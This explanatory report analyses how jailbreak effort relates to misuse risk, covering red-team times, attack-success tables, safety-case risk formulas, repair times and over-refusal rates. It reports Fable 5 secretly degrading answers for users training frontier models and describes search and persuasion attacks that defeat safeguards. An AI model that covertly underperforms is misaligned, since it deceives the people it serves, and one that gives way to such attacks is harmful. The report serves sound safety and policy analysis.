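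Complaints can lead developers to change safeguards within days. When users asked for help training frontier language models, Fable 5 initially gave them worse answers without telling them. Understanding AI reports that after a backlash, Anthropic promised to make the switch to a weaker model visible. It kept the restriction, but anyone testing its limits can now see when it applies.

A developer doesn't always have to choose between safety and usefulness. OpenAI's tests of trained refusals in biology, without other safeguards, show both improvements and trade-offs:

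| Model | Unsafe answers, severe requests | Unsafe answers, dual-use requests | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 on all three measures, so better training can help honest users and hinder attackers at the same time. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, however, the refusal rate for harmless questions fell from nearly a third to about 1%, while unsafe answers to dual-use requests roughly doubled. The tests leave out Sol's classifiers, so the deployed version is not necessarily easier to misuse.

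### How effort can fall without a new attack

If the cooking company gives in to complaints and raises its threshold from 40 back to 70, the attacker again needs five attempts instead of 20. The attacker doesn't need a new technique, since a disguise that the company used to block may start working again.

It is unknown whether this happened to Fable 5's biology safeguards, because Anthropic has not published attack times for the old and new versions. Anthropic says it checked that the retrained classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use content. If the classifier has become better at telling students' requests from attackers' requests, it could let more students through without helping attackers.

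The current version of Franco's study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), adds some evidence from the next model, Fable 5.1. It compares three Claude models on two kinds of automated attack. One searches for a working prompt by revising its attempts based on the model's replies, and the other makes a single attempt to persuade the model.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
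|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Search: successes among answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: successes among answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1 was the newest model and the easiest to attack. Search attacks succeeded 1.74 times as often against it as against Fable 5. Much of that difference came from Fable 5.1 answering more attempts, which accounts for a factor of about 1.4. Another factor of about 1.2 came from attacks succeeding more often when it did answer. Fable 5's higher refusal rate had therefore made it look more robust than it was when it answered.

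By contrast, Fable 5.1 was much less resistant than Fable 5 to persuasion, a known type of attack. Persuasion succeeded about once in 240 attempts against Fable 5 and once in 13 against Fable 5.1, and most of the gap remained when Franco counted only attempts that got an answer.

But Franco also used a newer AI model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may have made them more persuasive. He argues that a better attacker cannot explain all the results, because search attacks involving child safety succeeded only about half as often on Fable 5.1. He trusts the direction of the overall change more than its size. His tests also left out some of the safeguards of a deployed product, and they counted single harmful answers rather than universal jailbreaks.

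### Attackers who improve

Defences can also become less effective because attackers improve, as Davies says his own team has. He expects attacks to keep growing more complex in areas where dedicated adversaries focus their efforts, and thinks the field is a long way from solving the problem.

This affects any comparison between years. Let *D* be the work a system's safeguards would demand from an attacker of fixed skill, and let *A* be how productive the actual attackers are compared with that attacker. The measured time is *t* = *D*/*A*, so for two tests:

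*t*₂/*t*₁ = (*D*₂/*D*₁) / (*A*₂/*A*₁)

If UK AISI's testers became three times as productive between their two biology tests, the 42-fold increase in time would mean the safeguards had become 126 times as demanding. If defences and attackers both improve threefold, the measured time stays the same and doesn't show the defenders' progress.

Better access has the same effect as better skill, and OpenAI says the access it gave the private firms testing GPT-5.6 was unprecedented.

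Repeated testing can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Developers fix the weaknesses that their regular testers report, so each new system is best defended against the techniques those testers favour. The regular testers might then need ten hours to break a system that a newcomer with a different idea could break in one. Their rising times would overstate how much harder the systems had become for everyone else to break.

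Retesting an old system would help separate these effects. Suppose testers took six hours to break the cooking assistant in 2025 and six hours to break a new version in 2026. If testers with 2026 skills need only two hours for the 2025 version, then both the attackers and the defences have improved threefold. The people who broke the old version should not take part in the retest, because they would remember how they did it. The developer would also have to keep the old model and its original safeguards running.

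Without such retests, old jailbreak times go out of date even for systems that haven't changed. One that took an expert seven hours to break in 2025 might take far less time today, because attackers have had another year to invent and share techniques.

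## From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

A system that takes experts seven hours to jailbreak seems safer than one that takes them ten minutes. The argument behind this impression has four steps:

1. Experts need many hours to find a universal jailbreak.
2. Malicious users have less skill than experts, so they need even longer.
3. Many of them will give up or get caught before they succeed.
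4. The system will therefore contribute to less harm.

### Where the argument can fail

The first step doesn't hold for every system, as the ten-minute jailbreaks show. Where it does, the number of hours depends on how much of a project the attack has to cover. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the American think tank CNAS, UK AISI jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, then took days to extend the attack to agent sessions. CNAS cites Anthropic's model card for this and doesn't say that the attack was universal. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the institute's work as only progress towards a universal jailbreak. One consideration supports the first step: testers often see more of the safeguards than a criminal would and don't have to avoid bans, so an equally skilled criminal would probably need longer.

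The second step assumes that dangerous people are bad at jailbreaking. Anthropic's draft severity scale treats skill in hacking and skill with language models as separate. A professional hacker, for example, may know little about jailbreaks. But malicious groups can learn to jailbreak models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

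A novice can also pay a skilled person to find a jailbreak. At $100 an hour, a seven-hour search costs $700. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes how the company tries to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, makes the best counterargument. Buying a jailbreak on a black market adds a risk of detection, and the finder could instead earn up to $26,000 by reporting it to Anthropic. However, a dishonest finder might sell the jailbreak first and report it later.

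The third step holds best for people who are not very committed. Someone who wants a forbidden answer tonight will probably give up after an hour, but someone who has set aside three months for a project will not mind losing a day. Anthropic expects the weapons projects that worry it most to take weeks to months, so the people who could finish one are probably patient. Getting caught is a bigger obstacle for them than delay, because a ban or a police investigation can end the whole project. A long search for a jailbreak usually sets off more alerts than a short one, but someone who copies a finished jailbreak avoids most of them.

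The fourth step may fail even if the first three hold, because people who fail to jailbreak one system may get the same help from another, and some who succeed will still lack the skill to use what they learn.

### The example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a calculation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Davies and two of his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked on the paper. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published on 29 May 2025, the institute says it wants developers to be able to set thresholds for their safeguards and decide openly whether to release a model.

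The paper follows an imaginary developer. Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to large-scale harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's). This gives a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had got the model to fulfill after each hour of work. A figure such as UK AISI's seven hours is a single point on the curve. The rest of the curve shows whether later requests take as long as the first or almost no time.

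The developer tells the red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time, rather than actually banning them. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to open new accounts after a ban. Because this team can't break the law, experts adjust its result to account for illegal methods.

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The red-teamers must be more skilled than a novice and have at least the same resources. They receive bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, since shares might tempt them to go easy on it. They can also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs answers in a particular order. The developer can therefore treat their times as a cautious estimate of how long novices would need.

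The red team supplies only one of the model's seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts to cause harm per year | Judgement of threat specialists |
| *D* | Expected damage from each success | Judgement of threat specialists |
| *f*(*t*) | How the time people will spend varies between them | Judgement of threat specialists |
| *p*₀(*t*) | Chance of success after *t* hours without the assistant | Judgement of threat specialists |
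| *p*₁(*t*) | Chance of success after *t* hours with an unguarded assistant | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| *Q* | Requests per hour to an unguarded assistant | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| *E*(*r*) | Hours needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Red team |

An attacker with an unguarded assistant takes *r*/*Q* hours to make *r* requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes *E*(*r*) hours longer. If *p*₂(*t*) is the chance of success with the guarded assistant, then:

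*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

The model multiplies the number of attempts by the damage per success and by the average chance of success. It does this once for the guarded assistant and once for a world without the assistant, and subtracts:

added risk = *aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* − *aD* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The paper prints *p*₁ instead of *p*₀ in the second term. This must be a misprint, because with *p*₁, safeguards would appear to make the risk lower than if nobody had released the assistant.

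The result is the expected damage per year that the assistant adds. The developer releases the assistant only if this figure is below a threshold it has chosen in advance.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a forbidden wedding cake, and each success does $1,000 of damage. Eighty of them spend 100 hours each, and the other 20 spend 400 hours each. Without a cooking assistant, their chances of success are 1% and 4%, so they make an average of 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.04 = 1.6 cakes a year. An assistant without safeguards makes every hour ten times as productive, which raises the chances to 10% and 40% and the average to 16 cakes a year.

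Now the company adds safeguards, and its red team takes seven hours to find a universal jailbreak that then works on every request without further effort. Each attacker loses seven hours, so the chances fall only to 9.3% and 39.3%, and the total to 15.3 cakes. The table also shows the results if the search takes 70 hours, and if there is no universal jailbreak and each request needs its own seven-hour search. In the last case, attackers send one request for every four hours of other work, so each request takes 11 hours including that work.

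| Situation | Cakes per year | Cakes the assistant adds | Added damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1.6 | 0 | $0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 16.0 | 14.4 | $14,400 |
| Universal jailbreak, seven hours to find | 15.3 | 13.7 | $13,700 |
| Universal jailbreak, 70 hours to find | 9.0 | 7.4 | $7,400 |
| Seven hours for every request | 5.8 | 4.2 | $4,200 |

If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find, the added damage falls by only about 5%, because seven hours is a small part of a project that takes weeks. A 70-hour search still leaves more than half of the added damage. Most of that reduction comes from people with 100 hours, who make 2.4 cakes instead of 7.4, while the 20 persistent people still make 6.6 instead of 7.9. Safeguards that take seven hours to bypass on every request remove about 70% of the added damage, although the first answer still takes seven hours to get.

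If the company's threshold were $10,000, it could release the assistant only in the last two situations. But the table assumes that everyone has to find the jailbreak for themselves. If someone posts it online, the total goes back to nearly 16 cakes.

Clymer and colleagues plan for this by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly becomes available to everyone. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because people who start a project after the leak still need time to finish it. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which leaves a comfortable margin. They call the one-month limit arbitrary and leave open the problem of threats that need only a few days of help, which could include some cyberattacks.

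The model also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same whatever the developer does. A famous jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, in which case the model would underestimate the risk. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and suggest choosing cautious inputs to compensate. But they warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

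### Finding an attack and reusing one

If an attack takes seven hours to find and reaches 1,000 people, the search time works out to about 25 seconds per person (7 × 3,600 / 1,000). CNAS therefore wants the US government to judge a jailbreak partly by its diffusion, meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Its scale runs from an attack that only a single sophisticated team has, which is the case expert hours mainly describe, to a prompt that anyone can copy from a public page.

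Once a model is public, the first attack appears when the fastest searcher finds one. If 1,000 people search independently, and each would need 100 hours on average, the constant-rate model predicts the first success after about six minutes. Real searchers are less independent, because many try the same ideas first.

Reusing a jailbreak can take further effort. In Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025, the four people who got answers to all eight questions needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. After getting answers to seven questions, they still needed at least three more hours for the last one. For the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader, which a criminal would not have. However, only one of the four used a single universal jailbreak, so much of this time probably went into adapting narrower techniques. Clymer and colleagues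 count an attack as universal only if anyone can apply it trivially and it gets the same answers as unrestricted access, so reusing one would take almost no effort.

The developer's main defence against reuse is to repair the weakness quickly. Few repair times are public:

| Case | Time |
|---|---|
| Adjustments to Anthropic's classifiers | Often one to ten days, by its own estimate |
| New defences against more fundamental weaknesses, also Anthropic | Weeks to months |
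| Amazon's technique against Fable 5 | 18 days from the government's order to the announcement of a new classifier |
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT agent | One business day, according to OpenAI |

The ChatGPT agent flaws were partly ordinary software faults, which are usually easier to fix than jailbreaks. Fable 5 was offline for those 18 days, so users couldn't exploit the weakness. A repair that takes months would break the one-month promise in the example safety case, and the developer would have to restrict access in the meantime.

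Anthropic also tested how well it can block new attacks after seeing old ones. Using about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty, it generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though Anthropic says deployment can add days. The classifier blocked 21.5% of one set of harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%.

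These repair times start only when the developer learns of the attack, and a report that gets only an automated reply, like Barton-Cooper's to xAI, may not lead to a repair. The clearinghouse he and Gleave propose would publish repair times. To show how long users were exposed, it would also need to estimate how long each attack had circulated before anyone reported it.

Sharing an attack widely reduces the effort per user but makes the developer more likely to notice it. Suppose each additional user has a 1% chance of exposing the attack. If ten people use it, each person's share of the search is 42 minutes, and the attack has a 90% chance of staying secret. If 1,000 people use it, each share falls to 25 seconds, but the developer will almost certainly find out. A small group that can keep a secret may therefore be more dangerous than a large forum, even though each member spends more time.

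Anthropic expected in May 2025 that public, highly effective universal jailbreaks would work against its protected models on one day in every five to ten, or less often. At that rate, someone who needed help on 30 separate days would take 150 to 300 days to get it, while someone who could collect all the answers in one day would only have to wait for the next jailbreak. Anthropic thinks sustained advice would help an attacker much more than a short interaction, but it isn't sure. The example safety case assumes that attackers gain nothing from extra requests on the same day, which makes fast repairs look more effective than they would be against someone who collects all the answers at once.

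### When another model is easier to break

Suppose three cooking assistants can all explain how to make a wedding cake, and jailbreaking them costs $50, $500 and $14,000. An attacker who knows these costs pays $50, because he only needs the cheapest assistant that can do the job. Doubling the cost of jailbreaking the third assistant wouldn't affect him. If the first company improved its safeguards, his cost would rise to at most $500, because he could switch to the second assistant.

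The attacker has to pay $14,000 only if the first two assistants aren't good enough, for example because they can't work out how to keep the top tier from sliding. FAR.AI's average price for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 was $58, compared with a stated minimum of $14,200 for Fable 5. The difference therefore matters most for tasks that both models can do.

Anthropic reports that every weaker model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration that Amazon's technique obtained from Fable 5. If so, better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have kept the demonstration from an attacker, though they could still block the more difficult exploits that only Fable 5 can write.

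Once a downloadable model can do a dangerous task, attackers no longer need to jailbreak any company's hosted model to do it. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, citing external data, put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months.

Strong safeguards on one model rarely drive every attacker to another. Attackers don't have a list of how hard each model is to jailbreak, and some will try only the assistant they already use. Others will switch to a less capable model and get worse advice without realising it. Safeguards on a popular model can stop these people even when a better-informed attacker would go elsewhere.

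### How safeguards can buy time

The UK AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards will not prevent all misuse. Developing a model with a given capability gets cheaper every year, so more companies can build one, and it becomes very hard to make sure they all add safeguards. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems are still worthwhile, because they delay when dangerous capabilities become cheap and easy to get.

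An adaptation buffer is the period between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it. During this period, people can put the same capability to good use, governments can strengthen their rules, and society can prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that making the most of these buffers is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep advanced AI out of the wrong hands. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a crucial complement to restrictions on what AI systems can do.

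Preparation can be as valuable as stronger safeguards. If the wedding venues in the example could halve the damage from each forbidden cake, an assistant with no safeguards would add $7,200 in damage a year, slightly less than the $7,400 it would add with a 70-hour jailbreak and no preparation. In cybersecurity, defenders could use AI to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have equally good tools. Those fixes would still work after someone jailbroke the model.

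The length of the buffer depends mostly on how quickly other models catch up, and hours of jailbreaking effort don't convert into months of delay. If other models need six months to match the leading model, and someone publishes a lasting jailbreak of that model in the second month, attackers get the capability four months early. Such early access is less likely when jailbreaks take more effort to find, and fast repairs limit how long it lasts.

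Delay also helps only if people use it. A hospital that takes two years to update its software gains little from a six-month buffer. The argument is strongest when defenders already know what to fix and can fix it quickly.

### What effort leaves out

The hours needed to jailbreak a model don't show whether its answers help. In early 2025 Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, and a second had a model without safeguards. The third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them, so they didn't have to find one themselves. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak tool did no better than the group with only internet search, even though it got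 an extra day because of technical problems.

This jailbreak evidently made the model's answers much worse. The trial had eight people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much. Zhu and colleagues later found that the most capable models keep most of their ability when jailbroken, and they recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making models less capable.

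A correct answer is also useless to someone who can't act on it. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as a group with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with models would have. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, but the institute also reports that novices can complete difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though they may have been more diligent. In cybersecurity, an agent can do many of the steps itself, so the user's skill matters less.

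Finally, risk depends on how many people try, which red-teaming cannot measure. If 1,000 people a year attempted the forbidden wedding cake instead of 100, the added damage would be ten times as high. With 1,000 attempts and a jailbreak that took 70 hours to find, the assistant would add $74,000 in damage a year, over five times as much as with 100 attempts and a jailbreak that took seven hours.

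Anthropic considers the risk of AI-assisted weapons too uncertain to estimate from real-world statistics, so in 2025 it set itself the qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. Clymer and colleagues agree that the inputs to their model are highly uncertain, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. A developer can at least use one to see which inputs change the answer most. In the wedding-cake example, the number of attempts matters far more than whether the jailbreak takes seven or eight hours to find.
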